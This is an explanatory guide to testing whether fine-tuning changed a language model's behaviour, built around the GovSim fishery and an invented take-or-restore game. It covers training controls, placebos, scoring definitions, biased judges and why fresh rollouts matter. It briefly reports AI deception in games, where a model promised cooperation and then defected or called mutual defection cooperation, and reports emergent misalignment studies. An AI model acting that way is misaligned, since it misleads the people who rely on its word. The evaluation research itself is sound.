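# Testing whether fine-tuning changed a model's behaviour: fresh rollouts, random seeds and the limits of a single run

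## The question, and a shared-resource game to test it on

Fine-tuning means training an AI model further, after its main training, on a fairly small set of examples meant to change how it acts. The aim might be to make the model write in a house style, refuse certain requests, or regularly put something back into a common pot. Afterwards, the people who ordered the training want to know whether the model now acts differently, and whether the training is the reason. These two questions need different evidence, and testing a single fine-tuned model can answer the first without answering the second.

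The models discussed here are language models, each consisting of weights, usually billions of numbers, and a procedure that uses them to turn a text into a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Training runs example texts through the model, measures the probability it gave to the token that followed, and shifts the weights slightly to raise that probability. Fine-tuning does the same with new examples, or rewards the model for good behaviour instead of giving it text to imitate.

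### Adapters, checkpoints and conditions

Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, so many fine-tuning runs use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains only two thin matrices, B and A, alongside a weight matrix W. The model then computes with W + (α/r)BA instead of W. The rank r is the number of columns in B and of rows in A, and the constant α scales the added term. A square W with 4,096 rows has about 16.8 million weights, while a rank-16 adapter for it has 131,072, less than 1% as many.

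*The Memory Curse* (2026), a study of cooperation among language-model agents, followed a typical sequence for fine-tuning and testing a model. The researchers froze the weights of Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and trained a rank-16 adapter in three passes over their data. They then merged the adapter into the base weights and tested the merged model in four games.

That merged model is a checkpoint, a fixed set of weights that anyone with the file can reload and retest. One training run can produce several checkpoints. *Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution* (2026) studied whether personal agents that keep learning become easier to hijack through instructions hidden in what they read. Each run updated its adapter 64 times, pausing to save a checkpoint after the 32nd update. Before testing any checkpoint, the researchers confirmed that it loaded and that its weights differed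 from the base model's. If an adapter silently fails to load, the test measures the base model instead, and a result of "no change" is no evidence about the effect of fine-tuning.

A condition is one arm of a comparison. In a fine-tuning study, it is usually a training dataset and the recipe for using it (how many passes, what rank, how large the updates), or the base model with no further training. One condition can produce any number of checkpoints, because anyone can rerun the recipe on the same data. Conditions and checkpoints are easy to confuse when a study has only one training run per condition, since each condition then has one checkpoint.

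### Sampling, rollouts and seeds

To turn the model's probabilities into an action, software picks a token, adds it to the text, computes the next probabilities and repeats. This is called sampling. A setting called temperature, T, controls how random the picks are. If the model gives token *i* a raw score z_i, the software picks that token with probability proportional to exp(z_i/T). Suppose there are only two possible tokens, "take" with a score of 2 and "restore" with a score of 1. The software picks "take" 73% of the time at T = 1 and 88% of the time at T = 0.5. At T = 0, where by convention it picks the highest score, it always picks "take". The same weights can therefore produce "restore" 27% of the time or never, depending on a setting that is separate from training.

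Temperature can change the course of a game. In *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026), two copies of one model had ten steps to collect eight balls, and a pick succeeded only if exactly one copy chose that ball. At temperature 0 the pair never finished, because both copies chose the same ball, collided, revised their choices in the same way and collided again. At a higher temperature, they chose different balls on some steps by chance.

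A rollout is one complete attempt of this kind, from the starting position to the end, in which the model acts, sees the results and acts again. In its engineering guidance on testing agents, Anthropic calls one attempt at a task a "trial" and the record of it a "transcript" or "trajectory", and recommends several trials per task because outputs vary from run to run. A rollout differs from the answer to a single question because the model's early moves affect what it faces later. If an agent strips a resource in the second round, for example, it has less to draw on in the remaining rounds.

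Most of the randomness in training and in the episodes comes from a random number generator. A random seed is the number that starts the generator, and the same seed produces the same sequence each time. The training seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples and the starting values of the adapter (in standard LoRA, matrix A starts out random and matrix B starts at zero), so running the same recipe with a new training seed produces another checkpoint. The rollout seed fixes the random choices in an episode, such as its starting state and the sampling of the model's words, so the same checkpoint plays another game when given a new rollout seed.

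### The GovSim fishery

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GovSim, the Governance of the Commons Simulation, to test whether language models can share a resource without destroying it. In its fishery, five agents, all running on the same model, fish in a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month every agent privately requests a catch, and the simulation carries out the five requests at once. If the requests add up to more than the lake holds, the simulation hands out the fish one ton at a time, at random, among agents whose requests are not yet filled. The catches then become public, and the agents talk and can agree on limits or complain about each other. At the end of the month the remaining fish double, up to the cap of 100 tons. If the stock drops below 5 tons, the lake has collapsed and nobody catches anything more. An episode lasts 12 months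 at most.

Ten tons each is sustainable because the remaining fish double. Five agents take 50 tons, leaving 50, which doubles to 100. The group can take half of whatever is in the lake and find the same amount there next month. If each agent takes just two tons more, the group takes 60 and leaves 40, which doubles to 80. A second month at that rate leaves 20, which doubles to 40, so in the third month the agents ask for 60 tons when the lake holds only 40.

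If every agent keeps to 10 tons a month, each catches 120 tons over the year. If the group empties the lake in the first month, the agents average 20 tons each and catch nothing after that. Each agent is still tempted to overfish, because taking 20 tons while the other four take 10 gains it 10 extra tons immediately, while all five share the loss when the lake starts the next month at 80 tons.

Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models, and only a few of the most powerful ever sustained a resource. The best, GPT-4o, did so for the full 12 months in 53.3% of runs across the fishery and two related scenarios about grazing and pollution. The fishery was the easiest of the three, and GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo each sustained it in all five of their runs.

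Later reproductions have weakened the link with size to varying degrees. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, reran the fishery and found that the same models passed and failed as before. Among the models they added, the newer but very large DeepSeek-V3 survived the year, while the small GPT-4o-mini lasted one month. van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, also confirmed the original pattern, but found that models trained for reasoning, including the fairly small Phi-4, did better than general-purpose models of similar size. Silverio, Chezan and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, departed most clearly from the 2024 result, finding recent small models that sustain the resource, most notably DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B.

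Recent models can also fail. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) added a rule that each agent needs 7 tons a month to stay in the game, which a full lake can easily supply. In the version where agents could talk but not pass laws, the lake and all five agents survived in all five runs with GPT-5.4 Mini. With Claude Haiku 4.5, this happened in none of the runs, and the lake lasted 2.6 months on average. Rehm calls these figures descriptive because there were only five runs per model, which seems right. Still, such a large gap between two off-the-shelf models is reason enough to measure the base model before crediting any fine-tune with good behaviour.

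In this literature, "seed" can refer to a single episode or to a separate training run. Piatti and colleagues ran every simulation with five seeds, and since they trained nothing, these were rollout seeds, meaning five episodes with the same weights. (They set the temperature to 0 and still reported some randomness from the software that runs the models and from outside providers' servers.) Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, also trained nothing. They played GovSim at temperature 0.8, with five complete runs per condition. The conditions differed in things like the model used and what the prompt told the agents about how they regarded one another. In *Kant-Q* (2026), the agents are simple learning programs, with no language model involved. They first train on a simplified version of the fishery and then play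 the 12-month episode. The results average 200 rollouts *per seed*, so five seeds would mean five training runs and 1,000 episodes.

### An invented example: take or restore

The fishery tests restraint, since its agents cannot put fish back. The lake's survival depends on five agents and what they say to each other, so the survival rate is an imprecise measure of any one agent's choices. The game below is simpler, which makes the arithmetic easier to follow. The game and all its numbers are invented.

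A rollout lasts 20 rounds. In each round, an agent either takes 5 units from a common stock or restores 5 units to it at its own cost. The base model nearly always takes. A team wants a model that restores, so it fine-tunes the base model with a LoRA adapter on examples of agents restoring. It also produces a control-trained model, using the same recipe on matched data that contains no restoring. Each of the three checkpoints plays 50 rollouts, for a total of 1,000 choices per checkpoint.

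| Checkpoint | Further training | Choices to restore | Share | Average effect of its moves on the stock, per rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | None | 80 of 1,000 | 8% | 84 units lost |
| Trained on restoring | One run | 620 of 1,000 | 62% | 24 units gained |
| Control-trained | One run | 210 of 1,000 | 21% | 58 units lost |

The last column is calculated from the shares. At 62%, an average rollout has 12.4 rounds of restoring and 7.6 of taking, which is 4.8 more rounds of restoring, at 5 units each. On these figures, one checkpoint builds the stock up and the other two run it down.

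The team could ask two questions about this table. The first is whether the checkpoint trained on restoring restores more often than the other two. That question is about three particular sets of weights, all saved on disk, so if 50 rollouts from each leave any doubt, the team can run 500.

The other question is whether training on examples of restoring makes models restore. It concerns not just the three existing checkpoints but also those that the same data and recipe would have produced with other training seeds. The table has one run from each of the two training conditions. A second run on the restoring data might produce a model that restores in 58% of its choices, or in 25%, and further rollouts from the existing checkpoints cannot show which.

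## Defining the behaviour and what it is compared with

In the invented example, every choice to restore counts equally towards the 62%, whatever state the stock was in. This is only one way to measure whether "the model now restores instead of taking". The team has to write down which events count, what the denominator is and how big a change would be a success before seeing any results, because someone who picks the score afterwards can usually find one on which the training appears to have worked.

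Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) made a commitment of this kind in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*. They had fine-tuned models to reason in Greek, and then used rewards to train one of them to reason in English about a Greek question when instructed to. Before the reward training, it followed this instruction 44.8% of the time. They decided in advance to call the ability trainable only if this rate rose by at least 15 points and reached 60%, and to treat a rise of less than 5 points as no effect. The rate rose by 9.1 points, which would have been easy to present as a success without the rule. They instead reported that the reward had changed the model's behaviour, but not by enough to meet their threshold.

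### Four scores for one transcript

In a short version of the game with ten rounds, the stock starts at its maximum of 20 units, so an agent that restores when the stock is full gives up 5 units and adds nothing. The stock is low at 10 units or less and collapses at zero.

| Round | Stock before | Choice | Stock after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Restore | 20 |
| 2 | 20 | Restore | 20 |
| 3 | 20 | Restore | 20 |
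| 4 | 20 | Take | 15 |
| 5 | 15 | Restore | 20 |
| 6 | 20 | Restore | 20 |
| 7 | 20 | Take | 15 |
| 8 | 15 | Take | 10 |
| 9 | 10 | Take | 5 |
| 10 | 5 | Restore | 10 |

The agent restored the stock in six of ten rounds, so its share of restoring choices was 60%. Four of those six attempts added nothing because the stock was already full. The agent took 20 units and returned only 10, so its net return was −10. (Counting all the units it gave up, including those that never reached the stock, would give +10.) The stock was low at the start of two rounds, and the agent restored in one of them, or 50%. It fully succeeded on the fourth score, survival, because the stock never reached zero.

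Suppose a second agent alternates between taking and restoring, starting with a take. It has a lower share, 50%, but a better net return, 0. Its stock also survives and never drops below 15, so it has no score for restoring when the stock is low. Which agent is better depends on which score is used.

Real results also differ depending on the measure. In one group of trained agents in the *Kant-Q* fishery, the lake survived all 12 months, yet agents overfished in 16% of agent-months (one agent's catch in one month). *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) examined language models that could contribute up to 20 tokens to a group. Claude cooperated more often than Gemini (100% of the time compared with 96%) but gave fewer tokens on average (10.0 compared with 12.0).

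Survival is the crudest of the four scores because it gives only a yes or no per rollout, with little indication of how close the stock came to collapse. *Theory of Scene* uses a finer version, the percentage of the 12 rounds for which the pool stays above the collapse threshold. Even this version depends on all the players, so the share of restoring choices is the better main score for a claim about what one model chooses, provided the definition of a restoring choice covers some awkward cases.

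### Cases that test the definition

One fix for wasted restoring is to count only rounds in which the stock has room. The first agent then scores 2 out of 4. But the agent that alternates between taking and restoring scores 5 out of 5 for repairing damage it did itself, because each take makes room for the restoring move that follows.

Changing the game works better than adding another clause to the definition. The 20-round game can start with 100 units in a stock that holds up to 200. Even an agent that always restores or always takes then cannot fill or empty the stock before its last move, so every round offers a real choice and each rollout has exactly 20 opportunities. The share of restoring choices, *p*, also determines the net return, which is 100(2*p* − 1) units, or 24 units at 62%, so the two measures can no longer conflict. To find out what the model does when the stock is low,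 the team can start separate rollouts with a low stock and score only the first choice.

An agent might also take less without restoring anything. If the game let it choose the amount, cutting its take from 5 units to 1 would improve its net return over 20 rounds from −100 to −20. That restraint may be welcome, but the team set out to train restoring. The ordinary fishery tests only restraint, but a variant by Curvo and colleagues comes closer to testing restoring. In it, agents share a house that fills with trash, and each must spend time and resources to remove it. The arithmetic is the same as the fishery's, but the researchers had to invert two of the scores, turning total gain into total loss.

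When agents exchange messages as well as making moves, only the moves should count towards the main score. In *From Apology to Action* (2026), pairs of agents exchanged messages while playing a repeated game. Claude once proposed that both sides cooperate and then defected while its opponent cooperated. Another time, it described mutual defection as cooperation. A scorer who relied on the messages would have marked Claude as cooperative in both cases. Broken promises can be scored separately, as a share of the promises made. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Qwen made 143 explicit promises and broke 13.3% of them.

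Some output will be unreadable, for instance because the model writes an essay and never states a move. Suppose that in 1,000 choices a model restores 540 times, takes 360 times and gives unreadable output 100 times. Its restore share is 60% if the team drops the unreadable choices and 54% if it keeps them. Dropping them is risky because fine-tuning can itself cause unreadable output. One of Kirouane and Petrocheilos's models left out the requested answer line on 70% of Greek questions, while its base model did so on at most about 5% of questions in any subject. The safer rule is to keep unreadable choices in the denominator and report their number separately. The definition also has to state how the game handles them, because a game that counts them as takes will run down the stock.

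*Social Priors* (2026), which tested fine-tuned models in the GovSim fishery, dealt with format failures by giving every model, including the reference model, 100 steps of reinforcement learning on correctly formed tool calls. All the models therefore had the same format training, but the reference was no longer the untouched base model.

### The denominator

A percentage is hard to interpret without its denominator. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) first uses the rules of each game to identify where a player could profit by breaking a public announcement, then measures how often models did so. A low rate therefore can't be due to games in which breaking the announcement gained the player nothing.

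Conditional scores need particular care. Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Align Once*, trained a model to argue for cooperation in a ten-round game between two teams, A and B, whose members vote each round on whether to cooperate or defect. One of the scores they used to assess training examples was how well A kept cooperating after B had exploited it:

robustness = (rounds in which A cooperates just after B defected) ÷ (rounds just after B defected)

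Every game has nine such rounds if B always defects but none if B always cooperates, in which case the score is undefined (zero divided by zero). One of the opponents cooperates first and then copies A's last move, so A faces a defection only after defecting itself, and a team that never defects gets no score. The alternating agent had the same problem, and the solution is also the same, which is to fix the opponent or the starting position so that every model gets the same opportunities.

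The team should also say how it combines rollouts. If an agent restores in 9 of 10 low-stock rounds in one rollout and in 0 of 1 in another, the pooled share is 82%, but the average of the two rollouts' shares is 45%. Either method is acceptable, but the team should choose one before seeing the results.

### What each comparison isolates

In the invented game, the base model restored in 8% of its choices, and the checkpoint trained on examples of restoring did so in 62%, a gap of 54 points. That gap reflects all the effects of fine-tuning, including practice with the rules and the answer format, and any further training can shift a model's behaviour. The control-trained model had the same practice without the examples of restoring, and it restored in 21% of its choices. So 13 of the 54 points appeared without any examples of the target behaviour, and the gap between the two trained checkpoints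 is 41 points.

Hsing and colleagues' results show how much the choice of comparison can matter. They trained a control adapter with the same recipe on 10,607 general reasoning examples. A team of five unmodified agents cooperated in 24.8% of rounds. Replacing one with a cooperation-trained agent raised this to 62.2%, but replacing one with a control-trained agent also raised it, to 41%. The advantage of the cooperative training is therefore 37 points over the base model and 21 over the control. When all five agents were replaced, cooperation was 95.6% with cooperative training and 31% with control training, which is much better support for their conclusion that the content of the data caused the increase.

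The control was a loose match, since general reasoning examples contain no teammates or votes. A second experiment partly makes up for this. The researchers reran their pipeline with arguments for defection, and one agent trained that way cut cooperation among unmodified Llama agents from 62% to 13%. Exposure to the game alone would not raise cooperation in one experiment and lower it in the other.

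A placebo is a closer match. It is training data that keeps the form of the real data but removes what the model is meant to learn from it. İşcan (2026) asked in *Form, Not Content?* whether a small coding model could learn from descriptions of its errors. One adapter trained on 1,964 examples, each pairing a task and a failed program with a description of the program's error. The placebo adapter trained on the same descriptions, shuffled so that they no longer matched their tasks. Both adapters had the same settings and number of steps, and both fitted their training data almost perfectly.

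İşcan then gave each version of the model four attempts at each of 40 hard tasks. Judged by the visible tests, the version trained on real errors solved 8 tasks, the placebo version 10, and the model with no adapter 8. Under a rule fixed in advance, the real-error version had to beat each of the others by at least four tasks, but it beat neither. Because the versions differed on only a handful of tasks, İşcan concludes that the test failed to confirm any benefit from the error content, not that the versions are equally good.

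İşcan also tried putting the error information in the prompt, which shows more clearly what a placebo is for. The model solved 7 tasks in the baseline and 10 with live error information, a large enough gain to meet the threshold for that comparison. But it solved 12 with a placebo prompt that had the same layout and no error information. Anyone who compared the method only with the baseline would have credited the error information with the gain.

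A placebo can also remove too much. İşcan's first placebo prompt left out the programming task, which would have made the real prompt look good for a trivial reason. The mistake was found in a pilot run. For take or restore, the right placebo depends on how the behaviour is defined. If the target is restoring at all, the control data must contain no restoring. But if it is restoring *when the stock is low*, the team could keep the same number of restoring moves and shuffle them across high and low stocks.

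When training uses rewards instead of examples, a random reward can serve as the placebo. Kirouane and Petrocheilos rewarded one model for including the requested answer line, among other things, and trained another for the same number of steps on the same questions with random rewards. The share of answers without the line fell from 24.1% to 2.5% with the real reward and to 22.1% with the random one.

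The remaining comparison is the base model with an instruction to restore. If that model restored in 70% of its choices, the fine-tuning would have taught it only what it could already do on request. The training might still be worthwhile, because the fine-tuned model restores without being asked. The prompt has to be a serious attempt to produce the behaviour, since a weak one makes the training look better by comparison. Hsing and colleagues found that their trained 14-billion-parameter agent raised team cooperation more than its much larger teacher model did with a cooperative prompt, but Gemini 3.1 Pro with a cooperative prompt did better than the trained agent.

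### Checking that the comparison took place

All of this assumes that the adapter was running. To check, İşcan generated text with and without it from the same random seed. The outputs had to differ, which rules out an adapter that never loaded. Switching the adapter off had to restore the base model's output byte for byte, which rules out a difference caused by some other part of the software. İşcan also rebuilt 12 of the stored prompts from scratch, and all 12 matched exactly.

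Kirouane and Petrocheilos lost a whole round of testing because their software could not reload the adapters for one model family. They noticed only afterwards that they had run the base models instead of the fine-tuned ones.

Identical settings can also make a comparison unfair. In the same study, the Qwen base model reasoned at great length. It scored 20.8 with a limit of 1,536 tokens, which it reached before answering 670 of 1,000 questions, and 77.2 with a limit of 4,096. The fine-tuned versions reasoned much more briefly, so the shorter limit would have made the training look hugely successful. With the longer limit, the best of 15 fine-tuned versions scored 76.5, slightly below the base model.

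### Errors that survive repetition

Kirouane and Petrocheilos withdrew a claim that fine-tuning had made models worse at commonsense questions, because the result reversed when they changed the answer format. They had first found a loss of 3.0 points in all 12 fine-tuned models, and it looked as if the models were forgetting old skills as they learned new ones. When they asked the same 300 questions again and requested only the letter of the answer, the loss became a gain of 1.7 points.

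Results from twelve models could all support the same mistaken conclusion if the models were evaluated with the same flawed test. Suppose each run's measured change is *d* + *b* + *e*, where *d* is the real change, *b* is an error built into the test and *e* is chance variation between runs. Averaging over more training runs reduces the contribution of *e* but leaves *b* unchanged. The researchers examined chance variation separately by retraining one configuration with three seeds.

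The letter-only format does not always help. On logic questions, it lowered the base model's score to 29.6%, below the 33% expected from guessing. A team should therefore try its format on the base model first to see whether the scores make sense.

A scoring program can introduce errors. Kirouane and Petrocheilos's prompts asked for the answer on a final line, but an early scoring program searched the whole response and used the last option mentioned. A model that gave the right answer and then explained why the others were wrong was scored on the last option in its explanation. On one test, this gave the fine-tuned model a false advantage of 29.8 points. In take or restore, the same program would score "I restore, because everyone loses if I take" as a take.

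An average can also hide a real change. Hsing and colleagues tested their model before and after fine-tuning on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and both versions solved 83. But the fine-tuned model solved 13 problems that the original had failed, and failed 13 that the original had solved. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning disturbed the model's coding without changing its overall quality. Some of these 26 changes may just be sampling noise, and running the original model twice would show how many to expect from noise alone.

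For take or restore, a cancellation like this could hide the change the team cares about. Before training, a model that faces 50 low stocks and 50 high ones might restore 40 of the low stocks and 10 of the high ones. After training, it might restore 10 of the low stocks and 40 of the high ones. It restores 50% of the time in both cases, although after training it restores far less often when help is most needed. Reporting the results by stock level, from matched starting positions, would reveal this.

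### Automated judges and blinding

A program can read "take" or "restore" from the game's log, and a rule like that is the best scorer wherever it works. Other questions, such as whether a message contains a promise, require interpreting the text, and researchers often use another language model as the judge. The judge's input should not reveal which condition a transcript came from.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) tested judges by adding cues about a text's source, date or social framing. The judges often changed their verdicts, mostly without mentioning the cue in their explanations, so reading the explanations is not enough to check for this bias. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labels marking a text as the judge's own or another's can bias the judge in both directions.

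Hiding the labels is necessary but may not be enough. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked medical answers, some of which they had written themselves. With the names hidden, they favoured their own answers by 1.24 places. Showing the names reduced this bias by less than a tenth of a place, so the bias evidently came from something in the text itself. A team that used one model to write its training examples should therefore not use that model as the judge, because the fine-tuned model may have picked up the judge's style.

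Formatting quirks can also reveal which condition an answer came from or distort the score directly. Kirouane and Petrocheilos had a judge mark 58 pieces of Greek for grammar, and one fine-tuned model passed only 23. Its answers began with a stray formatting marker, which the judge treated as bad Greek. After the researchers removed the marker, the model passed 40. Its base model passed 32 out of 57, so the correction moved the fine-tuned model from below the base model to above it.

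A judge who is blinded to the condition still needs the facts of the game. To decide whether an agent kept a promise to restore when the stock was low, the judge has to see the stock. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tests the effect of such facts by giving one judge the output and a list of possible defects, and another the same material plus the facts that the output must respect. In *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (2026), judges scored models' responses to video clips, knowing the type of clip but not which model had written the response. The researchers also had the same judges rescore the same responses after removing one possible source of bias from the instructions. A team with saved transcripts can do this without running the model again. If the scores move when only the judge's instructions have changed, the difference comes from the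 judging and not from the model under test.

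## Why the behaviour must be looked for in fresh rollouts

Every score described so far needs transcripts of the model playing the game, which take time and computing power to produce. A model can improve on any of the numbers that training produces as a by-product, including several that look like evidence it has learned to restore, and still keep taking when it plays the game itself.

A rollout is fresh if the trained checkpoint makes all of the agent's moves, after training has ended, from a starting point that isn't in the training data. Transcripts from the teacher model that wrote the training examples aren't fresh rollouts. Neither are the episodes a model plays during reinforcement learning, because its weights are still changing.

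### Four substitutes

In the table below, the demonstrator is whoever produced the recorded episodes, such as a person or a stronger model.

| Measure | Who made the earlier moves | What it scores |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | The demonstrator | How improbable the model finds the text it is training on |
| Held-out loss | The demonstrator | The same, for transcripts kept out of training |
| Next-action accuracy | The demonstrator | How often the model's choice matches the recorded one |
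| Preference between fixed answers | Nobody, or the demonstrator | Which of two ready-made answers the model gives the higher probability |
| Fresh rollout | The model | The moves the model makes |

Loss is the average of −ln(*p*) over the tokens of a transcript, where *p* is the probability the model gave each token. If the recorded move is "restore", that token adds 2.53 to the sum if the model gave it 8%, and 0.48 if the model gave it 62%.

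Most tokens in a transcript are not moves, so the overall loss can fall sharply without any change in the moves the model makes. Suppose each round of the recording has 49 tokens of explanation and one token for the move. Before training, the loss averages 0.9 on the explanation and 2.53 on the move, or 0.93 overall. If training cuts the loss on the explanation to 0.4 and leaves the loss on the move unchanged, the overall loss drops by more than half, to 0.44, but the model still gives "restore" a probability of 8%.

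In *A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning*, Han (2026) fine-tuned a small coding model 16 times on recorded sessions of software agents. Loss on held-out sessions fell from 0.91 to between 0.37 and 0.49, but none of the 16 models produced a well-formed tool call, the structured command that an agent uses to operate a tool. Han attributes this to the data, in which tool calls made up at most 3% of the agent's turns. The test may also have contributed, since it stopped each answer after 300 tokens and some models used all of them on introductory prose. Full rollouts would have shown whether the models eventually made tool calls.

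Next-action accuracy is at least based on the model's moves. The software shows the model the first 11 rounds of a recorded episode, asks for its 12th move and compares that with the recording. It then shows the model the *recorded* 12th move before asking for the 13th, even if the model chose differently, so the model never has to deal with the consequences of its own choices.

Robotics offers direct comparisons between these measures and real performance, because many robot controllers also learn by imitating recordings. *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026) tested chess-playing robot models in 1,000 trials each. The model trained on 100 demonstrations had its lowest held-out loss early in training, when it never succeeded. By the end of training, its loss had more than doubled, but its success rate had risen to 10%. Models trained on five different amounts of data all had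 errors between 22 and 24 mm in predicting recorded movements, although their success rates ranged from 8% to 48%.

In other robot studies, some substitutes for rollouts did track success. *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (2026) also found no significant correlation between held-out loss and real-world success, but training loss and the error in predicted actions did correlate with it. In *Critical Interval MSE* (2026), the usual prediction error ranked models almost perfectly when they differed only in how long they had trained, but ranked them backwards when they differed in how much data they had seen. A version that concentrates on the critical moments of each task did much better, with a rank correlation of −0.87 with success across 27 models. So a substitute that works for one comparison can be useless for another, and rollouts are the only way to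 tell whether it works.

### The model's own moves decide what it meets next

In a rollout, one bad move can put the model in a situation the training data never covered, whereas in a recorded episode the demonstrator's good choices keep it in familiar ones. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) bounds the effect of such errors. Suppose that a model errs with probability ε per step in the situations the demonstrator meets, that each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, and that an episode lasts T steps. The model's expected total penalty can then exceed the demonstrator's by as much as εT². *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) adds that this bound is tight, meaning that in some tasks the excess penalty grows with the square of the episode's length.

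*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the intuition for how errors accumulate. If the model errs at each step with probability ε, the chance that its first error comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). If it never recovers, it loses that step and all later ones, which is T − t + 1 steps in a run of length T. Summing over t gives an expected loss of roughly εT²/2 steps when errors are rare.

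Suppose the recorded agent in the 20-round version of take or restore always restores, and the model matches it 95% of the time. The bound εT² is then 0.05 × 400 = 20 rounds, the length of the game, so it rules nothing out. The step-by-step sum is more informative. If a wrong move doesn't affect later ones, the model takes in one round out of 20 on average. If it always takes after its first take, it takes in 7.8 rounds on average and restores in the other 12.2. That is 61% of its choices, almost exactly what the invented checkpoint scored, so the same weights could score 95% on recordings and 61% in play.

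Longer rollouts make this worse. With an error rate of 1% per round, a model that never recovers loses on average 2.0 rounds out of 20, but 7.2 out of 40.

If a model is 95% accurate per step, and its errors are independent and equally likely in every round, the chance of a 20-round episode with no errors is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. This result depends heavily on the assumption about errors. A model that makes exactly one mistake in every rollout also has 95% accuracy per step, but it never plays a clean episode. A model that restores throughout 95% of its rollouts and takes throughout the rest has the same accuracy, and 95% of its episodes are clean. A few dozen rollouts are enough to distinguish these three models, even though their per-step accuracy is identical.

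Real errors are often not independent. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running sum of numbers from a dictionary that was always in view, and planted wrong answers among the models' own earlier answers. The more wrong answers a model saw, the more mistakes it made at turn 100, and this happened even in models with over 200 billion parameters. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) planted a single error while the small model Qwen3-8B was counting records, adding 10 to the count in one of its earlier answers. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number.

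Errors don't always lead to more errors, though. Sinha and colleagues found that Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Serval's model corrected itself within two steps when each message restated the true count. A game that displays the current stock every round gives the model similar help.

*The Memory Curse* has the most telling result on social behaviour. In a repeated game of trust, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in 6.9% of its moves when it could see the last 80 rounds of real play. When the researchers replaced 78 of those rounds with invented ones in which both sides cooperated, it cooperated in 97.4%. Mistral-7B's rate rose much less, from 34.8% to 45.4%. Recordings of a cooperative demonstrator also show the model a history of cooperation, so a next-action test on them could measure near-perfect cooperation in a model that hardly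 ever cooperates in its own games.

### When the penalty is smaller

The εT² figure is a worst case. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell show that if a single wrong move never adds more than *u* to the total loss, because a competent player could take over and repair the damage, the extra loss is at most *u*Tε. For 20 rounds, an error rate of 5% and *u* = 1, that is at most one round. But in this version ε is the error rate in the situations the model itself reaches, which can only be measured with rollouts.

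*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) weakens the worst case further. It proves that the amount of data needed for good imitation need not grow with the length of the episode, provided that the demonstrator's choices are not random and training uses the logarithmic loss defined above, which is also the standard loss for language models. This is a good reason not to assume that every fine-tuned model falls apart in long games. But the result only covers how much data suffices under certain assumptions, so a team still has to find out how its own checkpoint behaves.

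Studies of agents that operate phones and computers show that scores from recordings can err in both directions. In *UItron* (2025), the same model consistently did better in live tasks than on recordings, because it could recover from a slip in a live task, while one mismatch with a recording failed the whole task. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Libra*, point out that several clicks may be equally good when the recording contains only one, so a scorer marks sensible alternatives as wrong. They found that step-by-step matching predicted live success only weakly during reinforcement learning, though it predicted better when they stopped the model from drifting far from its original behaviour. By contrast, *OpenCUA* (2025) used a test that accepts more than one correct action per step, and its scores correlated clearly with live success when agents had at most 15 steps, but recordings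 ought to work best as a substitute for live tasks when episodes are short and scoring is generous.

### Fixed answers and free answers

A preference test compares the probabilities a model assigns to two ready-made answers, one with the target behaviour and one without. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) reports both this measure and free generation for three fine-tuned versions of a small model, one trained on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on reckless sports advice. Narrow training of this kind can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects too, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

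Haseeb and Tahir paired a misaligned answer with an aligned one for each prompt, subtracted the aligned answer's average log-probability per token from the misaligned answer's, and checked whether the difference had grown since fine-tuning. It had grown on all 50 pairs for the medical and financial models and on 49 of 50 for the sports model, and on nine of ten further pairs for each model. They then had the models write eight answers of their own to each of 168 prompts. A judge rated 26.8% of the medical model's answers, 34.5% of the financial model's and 27.3% of the sports model's as both coherent and misaligned.

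Both results can be true because training can make an answer more likely without making it the most likely one. On another nine pairs, the fine-tuned models still gave the aligned answer the higher probability per token in five or six cases. The two measures can differ in the same way when a model chooses between "take" and "restore". If training raises the probability of "restore" from 8% to 30% at every prompt, a preference test shows a shift on 100% of prompts, but the model still chooses "take" 70% of the time at temperature 1 and always at temperature 0.

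This comparison can't show how far fixed pairs overstate the behaviour in general, because the two tests used different prompts and the medical model had written both answers in every pair. Prompts clearly matter, since the misaligned share of free answers on the nine prompts just mentioned was 38.9%, 50.7% and 41.7%. The pairs did detect a real change in the right direction, but "49 or 50 out of 50" does not measure how often the model behaves badly.

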